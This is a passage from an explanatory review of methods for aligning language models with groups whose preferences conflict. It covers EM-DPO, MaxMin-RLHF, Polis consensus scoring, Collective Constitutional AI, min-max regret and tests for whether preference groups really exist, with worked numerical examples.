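EM-DPO did much better on the reward margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. Its margins ranged from 0.85 to 1.62, and it beat the models trained with known countries in all four cases. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found hidden structure within the countries. This is hard to believe, because all the simulated users from one country drew their answers from the same proportions and had no lasting differences of opinion. The repeated rounds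 of training may have widened the margins instead.

The k-means comparison is also a weaker test of EM-DPO than it appears. K-means always sorted users into two groups, based on the average embedding of the texts they preferred, while EM-DPO had four types. With more models to choose from, the best one for each country is likely to fit better. In the personality experiment with three phrases, EM-DPO was 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than k-means for each personality, although k-means had the larger reward margin for personality 1.

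### Assigning each person to a single type

Two papers from 2024 introduced simpler versions of this idea, in which each person belongs entirely to one type. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to their answers, refits each model using only the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the five-person example, the participant who chose two stricter replies would go entirely to type B. Type A would then consist of the two strictest participants, and its probability would rise from 0.80 to 0.875. Hard assignment tends to exaggerate the gap between types because it ignores doubt about which type the people in the middle belong to. When everyone has answered many questions, little doubt remains, and hard assignment gives similar results to the original version.

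Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on 60 simulated users, split evenly between two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 played the users based on written descriptions of their preferences. After four rounds, the method had sorted all 60 users correctly, and it did similarly well on two other pairs of groups. This shows that the method works when the types are real, distinct and equally common.

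The same researchers showed what happens to a small group without any sorting. They trained a single reward model on data from two groups and varied the ratio between them:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority was only twice the size of the minority, the model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. But the sorting test used groups of equal size, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm would have found the minority when the groups were unequal, which is when finding it mattered most.

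Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also assign each person to whichever of K reward models fits best. They first use everyone's data to learn a shared set of features, so the model for each cluster of people needs only its own weights on those features. They cluster people mainly because training a separate language model for every user may cost too much. They also prove a limit on how much worse the resulting models can be than the best ones for each person. One part of this limit grows with the number of clusters, and another depends on the differences between people in the same cluster. Using more clusters reduces those differences but makes each reward model harder to estimate.

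Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried an approach based on Park and colleagues' with data from real annotators. They used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to learn a list of numbers representing each of 21 annotators, and split the annotators into two groups. The groups' reward models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a model trained on everyone's comparisons. They call the work preliminary, and don't report a significance test or how well that last model did on each group separately.

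The evidence for groups among these annotators is weak too. Shashidhar and colleagues point to a similarity of 0.80 between two annotators in a version that represented each annotator by eight numbers. But 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and if the numbers were random, about one pair would be at least that similar. The study is also weak evidence against types, because even the pooled model barely beat a coin flip, so the models may have learned very little about anyone's preferences.

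Newer methods use the EM algorithm to estimate things other than a person's type. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) assigns a hidden type to each comparison instead of each person, so one annotator's answers can be spread over several types. This may help a system specialise by subject, but it doesn't identify groups of people. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates whether each answer is correct and how reliable each annotator is, so a small group that consistently disagreed with the majority could be classed as unreliable. Developers who want to find conflicts therefore shouldn't clean their data with such a method first. Work on types of people also continues in robotics. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant of EM to learn a reward model for each cluster of users, then trains a separate robot policy for each cluster.

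### Do people come in types?

EM-DPO assumes that there are a finite number of types and that everyone of the same type has the same reward function. Chidambaram and colleagues admit that real preferences probably vary continuously, but they argue that types are a standard approximation in psychology and economics and are easier to interpret. (Many of the methods that *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) reviews instead give each person an individual mix of shared factors.)

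A confident assignment shows which of the available types fits a participant better, but it doesn't prove that the types exist. Suppose a participant chooses the stricter reply 60 times out of 100. This is close to the midpoint between type A's 80% and type B's 30%, so neither type describes the participant well. Yet the model puts the participant in type A with a probability of more than 99.9%, because 60 such choices are thousands of times more likely from type A than from type B.

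A more useful test is to hold back some of each person's answers and see how well the model predicts them. In this example, if the participant is type A, they should choose the stricter reply about 80% of the time. If the real figure remains near 60%, the model is wrong about this person, and if it is wrong about many people in the same way, the types describe the population poorly. Developers should also compare the predictions with those of a single-type model, since there may be no clear types, as in the welfare study.

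### Do different types see different prompts?

Chidambaram and colleagues calculate each person's type from their choices and ignore which prompts they saw. They justify this by assuming that every type is equally likely to see any given prompt, so the probability of the prompts is the same for all types and cancels out of the formula.

This is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to annotators at random, but it often fails when users write their own. If type B is three times as likely as type A to ask for violent fiction, a single request for it should change even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of type B. EM-DPO would not use this evidence. A bigger problem is that type A's model would be trained on few examples of violent fiction, so a difference between the two models might reflect different training data instead of different preferences.

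*Mix- and MoE-DPO* lets the shares of the types vary with the prompt. Developers who want to group people can instead give everyone a random selection from the same set of prompts. If the data has already been collected, they can check whether people assigned to different types saw noticeably different prompts.

### How many answers does each person need?

If the company knew the probabilities for types A and B and assigned everyone to the likelier type, it would be right about 75% of the time with one answer per person, 87% with four, 96% with ten and 99% with twenty. It would need more answers if the types had more similar preferences. It would also need more with realistic reward models, because it has to estimate them from the same data.

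Recruiting more people doesn't fully make up for having few answers from each. In Park and colleagues' limit, the part that grows with the number of clusters shrinks only when each person answers more questions. More people do help estimate the overall mix of types. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons per person are enough to identify that mix under mild conditions. But a company can know that 30% of its users belong to a type without knowing which users they are.

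Even two answers are useful only if the company can tell that they came from the same person. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), developers need at least this information about annotators to train one system on the average of different types' rewards. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that an earlier method, which infers a hidden preference variable for each annotator, also requires training data that shows who gave each answer.

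### Choosing the number of types

To choose K, the number of types, developers need to test the model on answers it wasn't trained on. They can't rely on how well it fits the training data, because an extra type can always duplicate an existing one, so the best possible fit never gets worse as K increases.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types, K, using a validation set that included users from every simulated group. Accuracy showed no trend as K increased. The reward margin peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, so they chose four for both experiments. That matches the four countries in one experiment, but they had built the personality data in the other from three personalities. Their measure also takes the best model for each group, which favors larger values of K. With real people, developers wouldn't know which groups to include in the validation set,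 and might leave out the one they most need to find.

A wrong K doesn't always matter. If two inferred types have nearly the same preferences, the company can merge them after comparing their reward models. Types that the algorithm has wrongly merged are much harder to notice.

### Unlucky starts and swapped labels

EM can settle on a poor answer. If both types in the five-person example started with a probability of 0.5, each participant would belong to each type with probability 0.5. Refitting would give both types a probability of 0.5 again, and EM would stop without finding any difference between them. EM-DPO starts with identical copies of one model, which would cause the same problem, so Chidambaram and colleagues use k-means to make the first assignments. A bad k-means grouping can lead to bad types.

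Chidambaram and colleagues say that EM has better guarantees than hard assignment, while *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* objects that EM-DPO lacks guarantees. Both have a point, because EM never makes the recorded answers less probable from one round to the next if each refit is exact, but it may not reach the best possible set of types. Training a language model also isn't an exact refit. As with k-means, developers can try several starting points, which is quick for small models but for EM-DPO means retraining K language models in every round of every run.

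The names of the types are arbitrary. Swapping A and B throughout the model doesn't change its predictions, so the strict participants may be type A in one run and type B in another. Averaging those two runs by name would give both types a probability of about 0.53 for the stricter reply, erasing the difference between them. To check whether two runs agree, developers should compare which people each run groups together.

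### Why a small type can disappear

EM fits the types to all the answers, and a small group supplies few of them. Suppose 60% of users choose the stricter reply 20% of the time, 35% choose it half the time, and 5% choose it 90% of the time. With only two types and plenty of answers per person, the best fit combines the last two groups into a type that chooses the stricter reply 55% of the time. This combined type describes the 35% fairly well and the 5% very badly. Giving the 5% their own type would fit worse overall, because the other two groups would then have to share one.

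It also takes stronger evidence to identify a member of a small type. In the first example, the participant who chose three stricter replies out of four had an 84% chance of belonging to type A. If type A made up only 5% of the population, the chance would be 22%, and the participant would count mostly towards type B. The hard assignment in *MaxMin-RLHF* ignores the types' shares of the population, so it would still put this participant in type A. But most people who gave such answers would belong to type B, and including them would make the estimate of type A's preferences less accurate. Someone who chose eight stricter replies out of ten would still have a 92% chance of belonging to the small type, so collecting more answers from each participant can solve this part of the problem.

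The survey experiment is somewhat encouraging about small groups. Britain had the fewest users, yet EM-DPO improved accuracy over the single model by 2.9 percentage points there, more than for any other country. But Britain still made up 15% of the 1,500 users, or 225 people with 32 answers each. Neither this experiment nor the sorting test in *MaxMin-RLHF* shows whether EM can find a group of 5% or less.

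### Hidden types and demographic groups

Developers could instead group people by known characteristics such as age, country or education. This is simpler and shows directly whether a particular community is worse off. It also works when the groups overlap heavily, as it did for welfare claimants. But it finds only the divisions developers thought to ask about, and the average for a demographic group can hide disagreement within the group.

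Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people belong to type A. Younger people will then choose the stricter reply 60% of the time and older people 50% of the time. The age groups differ by 10 points, although the types differ by 50. A system tuned separately for each age group would still give many people in both groups the wrong setting.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that demographic differences inevitably divide people into groups with different preferences. Their experiments don't test this claim, because the researchers assigned preferences directly to simulated users. The EM-DPO survey experiment comes closer, since its users were labeled by country. The inferred types gave higher accuracy than the country labels for Britain and Mexico, but lower accuracy for Indonesia and Pakistan. Chidambaram and colleagues don't report how many users from each country ended up in each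 type, so the types could have matched the countries closely or hardly at all.

Research on AI systems that label data offers indirect evidence that demographic traits are a weak guide to people's judgements. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compares language models' labels with labels from human annotators in different demographic groups. Even where a model was significantly more likely to agree with one group than another, the probabilities of agreement were all between 0.46 and 0.55. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites several studies in which telling a model about annotators' demographic traits sometimes made it agree with them more and sometimes less. If those traits largely determined people's answers, including them would probably have helped more consistently, though the failures could also come from the models' stereotypes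 about each group.

Developers who have both kinds of data can measure the overlap by counting how many people from each demographic group belong to each type. If a type consists mostly of people from one country, they should check whether its members want something different or understood the questions differently. If a type is spread evenly across every recorded characteristic, developers could not have found it by comparing demographic groups, and they would have to read its members' answers to learn what they have in common.

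## From groups to a goal

After finding conflicting groups, developers still have to decide what to build, and the same answers from users can lead to very different systems. If some users want a strict filter and others want none, a company can keep only the rules that both groups support, train one compromise system for everybody, treat the groups separately, or ask someone else to decide.

### Rules that every group supports

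Polis scores each statement by how well it does in every group. The group-aware consensus (GAC) of a statement s is

GAC(s) = product over all groups g of P(agree | g, s)

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree". A pass therefore lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group does.

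In the six-person example, two of the three people in each filtering camp agree with statement D, that the chatbot should explain every refusal. To find distinguishing statements, Polis estimates a group's agreement as (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes). This formula gives 3/5 for each camp, and multiplying the two estimates gives D a score of 0.36. Statement A, to filter violent content for everyone, has estimates of 4/5 and 1/5, so it scores 0.16, as do the other two statements about filtering.

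This gives small groups more protection than a simple vote count. If 90 people in one group accept a rule and all 10 people in another reject it, the rule has 90% support overall but scores only 0.08. A rule that 60% of each group accepts scores 0.35. But the protection works only if the software has found the small group. If it had treated all 100 people as one group, the first rule would score higher than the second, 0.89 to 0.60.

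Splitting people into more groups also tends to lower the score. A statement that 90% of every group accepts scores about 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. The number of groups Polis reports depends partly on how the software reached its answer, so the same rule could pass or fail a fixed cut-off even if no one changes their vote.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used group-aware consensus to choose the principles for a language model. They believed it was the first large language model trained on principles from a public consultation.

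The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. To take part, people had to have talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The filter probably made the sample overrepresent people interested in AI. The researchers assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than the two they set.

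The researchers started the Polis conversation with 21 statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement.) Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as reporting illegal activity. That left 275 statements, and participants voted on at most about 14% of them on average, so Polis had to fill in most of the vote matrix before it sorted people into two groups.

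The average score was 0.64 and the median 0.70. The researchers wanted their constitution to contain as many ideas as Anthropic's existing one, which had 95, because they thought a similar length would make training more likely to succeed. They took the highest-scoring statements until they reached 95 ideas, which produced a cut-off of 0.723. They did not base the cut-off on a judgement about how much support a rule needs. With two groups, a statement could pass if 85% of each group agreed, or if everyone in one group and about 72% of the other did.

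The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Human raters also compared both models with Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic model whose Elo score they set at zero:

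| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were about equally capable and equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution led by 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this only just significant, and elsewhere describe the models as equivalent. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

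None of these tests measured how well the model served each group. The raters were paid contractors, not the people who had voted, and nobody asked whether members of either group preferred the new model to the old one. The experiment shows that a developer can train a usable model on rules that two groups support, but it can't show whether either group was left with a large regret.

### What happens to the rules that drop out

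Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups were opposites. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers wrote both themselves to cover a range of perspectives.

Some rejected statements need no replacement. One participant proposed that AI should be an ordained minister, and the developers could drop the idea without deciding anything else. The choice between liberty and the common good is different because users will keep raising it. If someone asks how to get around a quarantine they consider unnecessary, the model has to help, refuse or do something in between, whether or not its constitution covers the case.

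The finished constitution contains milder versions of both ideas. One principle favours responses that encourage the common good, and another favours responses that respect human autonomy. The constitution doesn't rank them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. The outcome then depends on the model's earlier training and on the prompts its developers chose, so the developers still influence the decision but nobody has to defend it. The six-person example has the same problem, because a company that kept only statement D would have a chatbot that explains its refusals but has no rule about what to refuse.

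People can also agree on a rule and disagree about what it should do. Under one principle in the public constitution, the model should choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. The principle had passed the cut-off, but it left anyone who wanted a horror story worse off. It also fits awkwardly with another of the constitution's principles, which favours going along with users' questions "without filter". Participants had voted on general statements without seeing how a model might apply them, and the researchers suggest showing examples in future.

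This makes the low level of disagreement in the study less reassuring. For each statement, the researchers calculated

polarisation index = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The median index was 0.25, where 1 means an even split, and they concluded that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave. But a statement that 90% accept and 10% reject has an index of only 0.2, even if the 10% are all the members of one group.

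### Three ways to choose one compromise

When the system needs a rule and the groups disagree, developers can train one model to balance the groups' preferences. Suppose 60% of the chatbot company's users belong to group A and 40% to group B. Suppose also that group B benefits less from the chatbot under any policy, perhaps because the chatbot works poorly in their language.

| Policy | Value to A | Value to B | Average value | Lowest value | A's regret | B's regret | Worst-group regret |
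|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filtering | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Moderate filtering | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No filtering | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Three common objectives lead to three different policies:

- **Average reward** favours strict filtering, because group A is larger and gains more from it.
- **Max-min reward** makes the lowest group's value as high as possible. It favours no filtering, which gives both groups 4.
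- **Min-max regret** makes the largest regret as small as possible. It favours moderate filtering, which costs each group 2.

Max-min reward, the objective in *MaxMin-RLHF*, makes sense if group B's low values mean that its members really are worse off. But compared with moderate filtering, it gives each member of group B 2 more points and each member of group A 4 fewer. It also selects the only policy whose worst-group regret exceeds the tolerance of 4 from the earlier filtering example.

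The bigger difficulty is that comparisons don't reveal which group is worse off. Adding 100 to all of group B's values wouldn't change any choice that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. But group A would then have the lower values under every policy, and max-min reward would switch to strict filtering. The other two objectives would still choose the same policies.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves a general version of this point. Suppose a rule combines the types' rewards for an output into one score, and the resulting ranking must be the same for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. Under mild conditions, the rule must then be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. This excludes max-min reward and Nash welfare, which multiplies the rewards together. It doesn't exclude min-max regret, because regret depends on the best alternative output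 as well as the output being scored.

The paper recommends the plain average on the grounds that any other weighting counts people unequally and needs a strong justification. A developer might have one if, for instance, group B's members depend on the service and group A's don't. The proof narrows the choice to weighted sums but doesn't determine the weights.

### Why anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average

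Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to determine average reward, though it looks like the easiest objective to learn. Suppose 70% of users prefer strict filtering to no filtering by 1 point and 30% prefer no filtering by 4 points. The first group chooses strict filtering 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time, so strict filtering wins 51.7% of all comparisons. But on average, users prefer no filtering by half a point (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5).

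In a second population, everyone prefers strict filtering by 0.07 points. It again wins 51.7% of comparisons, but here it also has the higher average value. The two populations have different best policies, but no amount of anonymous data on this question can tell them apart. This is because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers an option by 4 points chooses it 98% of the time, so a much stronger preference would barely change their choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that the problem arises for any continuous model of choice with at least two types and two outputs. Halpern and colleagues describe the one exception, in which the probability of a choice rises linearly with the strength of preference.

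Asking each person twice helps because people in the first population would give the same answer both times about 71% of the time, compared with about 50% in the second. Developers can use such pairs of answers to approximately correct the training formula, which moves the trained model closer to the true average.

Standard training doesn't estimate the average at all when types differ. With unlimited data and a separate score for each output, it ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an output wins against a randomly chosen alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally common types of reader:

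| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but they win about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so standard training ranks them first. The paper calls this "mediocrity promotion". It is a fault if the aim is the highest average. Under min-max regret, however, medium summaries are the best fixed choice, because their largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for the other two.

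The Borda count also depends on which outputs developers happen to compare, which is harder to defend. The same paper estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew surveys and found that a different mix of comparisons could change the ranking of the answers for 306 questions, including the top answer for 136 of them. Halpern and colleagues point out that if a model produces many versions of one answer, these near-duplicates can also alter the scores of all the others, much as repeated statements can alter the groups in Polis.

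Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value such methods can lose. They put each user's values between 0 and 1 and divide the best achievable average by the average that a method achieves. The result depends on a constant, b, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. If each person answers only once, every method has a worst case of at least

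(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

When b is 5, someone who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so in the worst case users could on average have been about two and a half times as well off. The worst case gets worse as choices become more reliable, because mild and strong preferences then produce nearly the same answers.

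For large b, the worst case for standard reward learning is at least twice as bad as this limit. It can be exponentially worse when training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. Nash learning from human feedback essentially reaches the limit. This method looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half the time against those of any other policy. It would still choose strict filtering in the 70–30 population above, even though having no filtering gives a higher average. Gölz and colleagues' results are for the populations where each method does worst, so they don't show how much real users lose.

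Developers can recover the average exactly if they have an answer from every type on every comparison and people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Each type's odds of choosing x over y are exp(d), where d is the difference between that type's scores for x and y. Multiplying these odds gives the odds that all types choose x rather than all choosing y, which equal exp(sum of the ds). Dividing the logarithm of those odds by the number of types gives the average difference. This method uses only the comparisons on which every type agreed. With more than three types, no loss function of the kind that trains a language model directly on comparisons can recover the average and also use the comparisons on which types disagreed.

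The paper tested this on a dataset of chatbot conversations, relabelled by three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained in the usual way matched the true average on 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous answers matched it on 93.9%. Unanimous answers also improved language models trained directly on the comparisons, from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get these answers, the researchers resampled the simulated types' choices until they all agreed. Developers can't do this with real annotators, and discarding the annotators' disagreements could waste most of the data. More practically, the paper suggests learning a reward model for each type and averaging the results, which requires developers to find the types first.

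### Training for the smallest worst regret

Min-max regret also requires the types. Chidambaram and colleagues get them from EM-DPO, their algorithm for finding hidden types, and then train a single model for everyone:

1. Give each type the same weight.
2. Train the model on everyone's comparisons. A participant counts for more if they probably belong to a type with a high weight.
3. Calculate each type's regret by comparing the new model with the one that EM-DPO trained for that type.
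4. Increase the weights of the types with the most regret and return to step 2.

They tried this on the simulated survey respondents and the invented personalities from their earlier experiments. The table shows the regret of the type that did worst:

| Method | Survey respondents | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One ordinary model | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the types' models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

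Compared with an ordinary model, the method reduced the worst regret by 46% for the survey respondents and 17% for the personalities. Chidambaram and colleagues write that it almost halved regret in the personality experiment, but this is true only in comparison with the equal mixture. One of the other personality types did slightly worse under the method than under the ordinary model, with a regret of 1.74 instead of 1.46, which is possible because the objective depends only on the worst-off type.

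These figures measure regret for the types that EM-DPO inferred, not for the countries or personalities behind the data. If the algorithm misses a small group, the calculation leaves out that group's regret, and the developers may believe they have protected everyone.

### Giving each group its share

In the divided town described at the start, 80 people firmly want a fast benefits program and 20 want a careful one, so any rule that always picks one option disappoints somebody. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose choosing each option with a probability close to the share of people who like it best. The town would get the fast program about 80% of the time and the careful one about 20% of the time. Standard reward learning and Nash learning would always choose the fast program, even if it led by only 51 to 49.

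With three or more options, pairwise comparisons don't show what share of users likes each option best. In the earlier example, two equal camps rank the filtering options in opposite orders, so every comparison splits 50–50, but moderate filtering is nobody's favourite. Every comparison would also split 50–50 if all six possible rankings were equally common, but each option would then be the favourite of a third of users.

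Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits on the share of people who like each option best. An option's limit is its lowest win rate against any other option. People whose favourite is moderate filtering would choose it every time, so if it wins only 50% of comparisons with strict filtering, at most 50% of people can like it best. The method gives each option a probability in proportion to its limit. In the example all three limits are 50%, so each option gets a third. If there are two camps, supporters of strict filtering make up half the population, so they get two-thirds of their proper share. Developers can calculate this guaranteed fraction from the data by dividing 1 by the sum of the limits (here 1/1.5). But with M options, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population.

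The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard reward learning chose films that beat a random alternative 77.8% of the time, but it gave some groups none of their share. The proportional method won 59.9% of the time and gave every group at least 49% of its share. A setting lets developers move between these extremes. They can't fully achieve both majority wins and proportional shares, because a rule that always picks an option that beats every other by majority vote never picks the favourites of people who prefer something else.

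The results for language models were less clear. On simulated questions about favourite colours, the method raised the fraction of its share that the worst-off group received from zero to 9%, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. In a more realistic test with different writing styles, that fraction rose from 38% to 50% and the win rate hardly changed. In a second realistic test, where the groups differed in expertise, the fraction rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences in both realistic tests and judged which group each output suited, so the figures are rough.

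The method assumes that each person always answers according to a fixed ranking. In the undecided town, where everyone would pick the fast program four times out of five, the method would run the careful program 20% of the time, although nobody there prefers it. Developers should therefore ask each person the same question several times to check that the disagreement persists before they divide anything in proportion.

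Proportionality also depends only on first choices. In the table with groups A and B, a 60–40 lottery between strict filtering and no filtering is worth 7.6 to group A and 1.6 to group B. Both groups would be better off with moderate filtering, a compromise worth 8 to A and 2 to B. The method is more useful when no good compromise exists or when a small group might try to gain control by misreporting its preferences.

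### Separate models

Developers can avoid a compromise by training a separate model for each group. If group A gets strict filtering and group B gets none, their values are 10 and 4, and neither group has any regret. This requires extra training and storage, and developers have to work out which group each new user belongs to.

The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example with known types, four answers were enough to place about 87% of people correctly. If the company misplaced 13% of each group, the average regret would be 0.78 for group A and 0.52 for group B, well below the 2 points each loses under moderate filtering. But the losses would fall entirely on the misplaced people, who would lose 6 points in group A or 4 in group B whenever they used the chatbot, so they would need an easy way to switch. Often it is simpler to ask users which version they want, and then the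 company would use the groups mainly to decide which versions to offer.

Separate models, like an optional filter, do little for people who worry about how others use the system. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also favors a single model when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A benefits agency could let claimants choose between a fast decision and a careful one, but it would still need one rule for who is entitled to the money.

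### Returning the decision to people

If no available policy keeps every group's regret within the tolerance, developers can ask the groups to discuss their disagreement. Huang and colleagues contrast social choice theory, which combines people's preferences by a formula, with deliberative theory, which relies on people weighing one another's arguments, for example in citizens' juries. Polis borrows from both, since participants write statements for one another, but in this study they didn't discuss the statements. The researchers think that discussion could have produced a more considered result, and that trade-offs between conflicting principles need much more human input than they received in this study.

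Discussion is most useful when the groups have misunderstood each other, disagree about facts or haven't thought of an option that would suit both. The two filtering camps, for example, might find that everyone can accept an adjustable default. If the groups understand each other and still want incompatible things, someone has to decide which group loses and by how much.

That person needs to ask how much weight each group's members should get, which is a more specific question than which group is right. In the table with groups A and B, strict filtering has the highest total value if everyone counts equally. Moderate filtering has the highest if each member of group B counts for between 1.5 and 3 times as much as a member of group A, and no filtering does if they count for more than 3 times as much. A decision-maker can argue for or against such a weighting, for instance on the grounds that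 group B is already badly served. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* accepts that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and calls the choice of how to combine preferences a social and policy question, not a purely technical one.

Huang and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, argue that people may accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. The losing group could judge its fairness only if the decision-maker published the options, each group's estimated regret and the reasons for the choice. A benefits agency usually answers to a minister, and claimants can often appeal. A company that runs a chatbot in many countries has no obvious equivalent to these checks, so it would have to set up an outside body with real authority or make the decision openly in its own name.

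## When preferences vary continuously

Max-min reward, min-max regret and separate models all start from a list of groups. Clustering algorithms produce such a list even if the population has no distinct groups. If preferences shift gradually along a scale, a company using that list may treat people who nearly agree as opponents and overlook a conflict between people at the two ends.

### Dividing people who have no groups

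Suppose the chatbot company asks users how strictly it should filter, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as strictly as possible), and every answer is equally common. As with the polarisation measures, k-means with k set to 2 splits this population in the middle, with centres at 0.25 and 0.75. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, so it is 1/12 for the whole population and 1/48 within each half. The two groups therefore explain 75% of the variance, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of two camps even though the answers are spread evenly.

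Answers that follow a bell curve give a similar result. K-means cuts the curve at its average, and the two groups explain 64% of the variance. Adding groups always explains more:

| Number of groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 75% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Bell curve | 64% | 81% | 88% | 92% |

Splitting users into two groups puts those who answered 0.49 with those who answered 0 instead of those who answered 0.51. A report about a "lenient camp" and a "strict camp" would then present users who gave nearly the same answer as opponents.

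Some common checks miss this mistake. The silhouette score for the even spread averages 0.63, almost the same as the 0.64 for the two filtering camps in the six-person example. The score is also undefined for a single group, so it can't show whether people are better left undivided. Polis also never reports fewer than two groups. Testing whether the groups' average answers differ doesn't help, because k-means groups people by their answers, which makes the averages differ even when there are no distinct groups. If the company used k-means to split 100 people from a bell curve into two groups, the groups' averages would differ by about 13 standard errors.

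### Tests for real groups

A better check is to run the same algorithm on simulated people who have no groups. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, call their version the gap statistic. Let W be the sum of squared distances between people and their group's centre. For k groups,

Gap(k) = average of log W in the simulated data − log W in the real data

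If the gap rises when k goes from 1 to 2, splitting people into two groups reduces W by a larger proportion in the real data than in the simulated data. For the bell curve, the split reduces W to 36% of its original value, compared with 25% for evenly spread simulated answers. The gap therefore falls, and the method correctly finds one group. Tibshirani and colleagues found that the method usually did better than others in simulations.

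The result depends on how analysts simulate the ungrouped people. Suppose the company asks about strictness twice in different words, and everyone gives the same answer both times. Two groups still explain 75% of the variance. But if the simulated people answer the two questions independently, two groups explain only 37.5% of the variance in their answers. The gap therefore rises, making a single continuum look like separate groups. To avoid this, analysts need to simulate answers with correlations similar to those in the real data.

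Other tests look for more than one peak in the answers. Two clear peaks rule out a simple bell curve, but they can appear because people prefer round numbers. Yes-or-no votes can have two peaks even when everyone is wavering. Distinct groups can also produce a single peak. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped answers and the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The gap between claimants and non-claimants in the UK welfare study was far smaller than that.

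Analysts also check stability by drawing new samples of participants, grouping each sample, and seeing whether the same people stay together. An unstable grouping is a poor basis for an objective, but even a stable one may not reflect a real boundary. If the company surveyed two separate samples of 1,000 people from the even spread, k-means would split both close to 0.5, and the two splits would classify roughly 99% of users the same way.

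### Categories and dimensions in psychology

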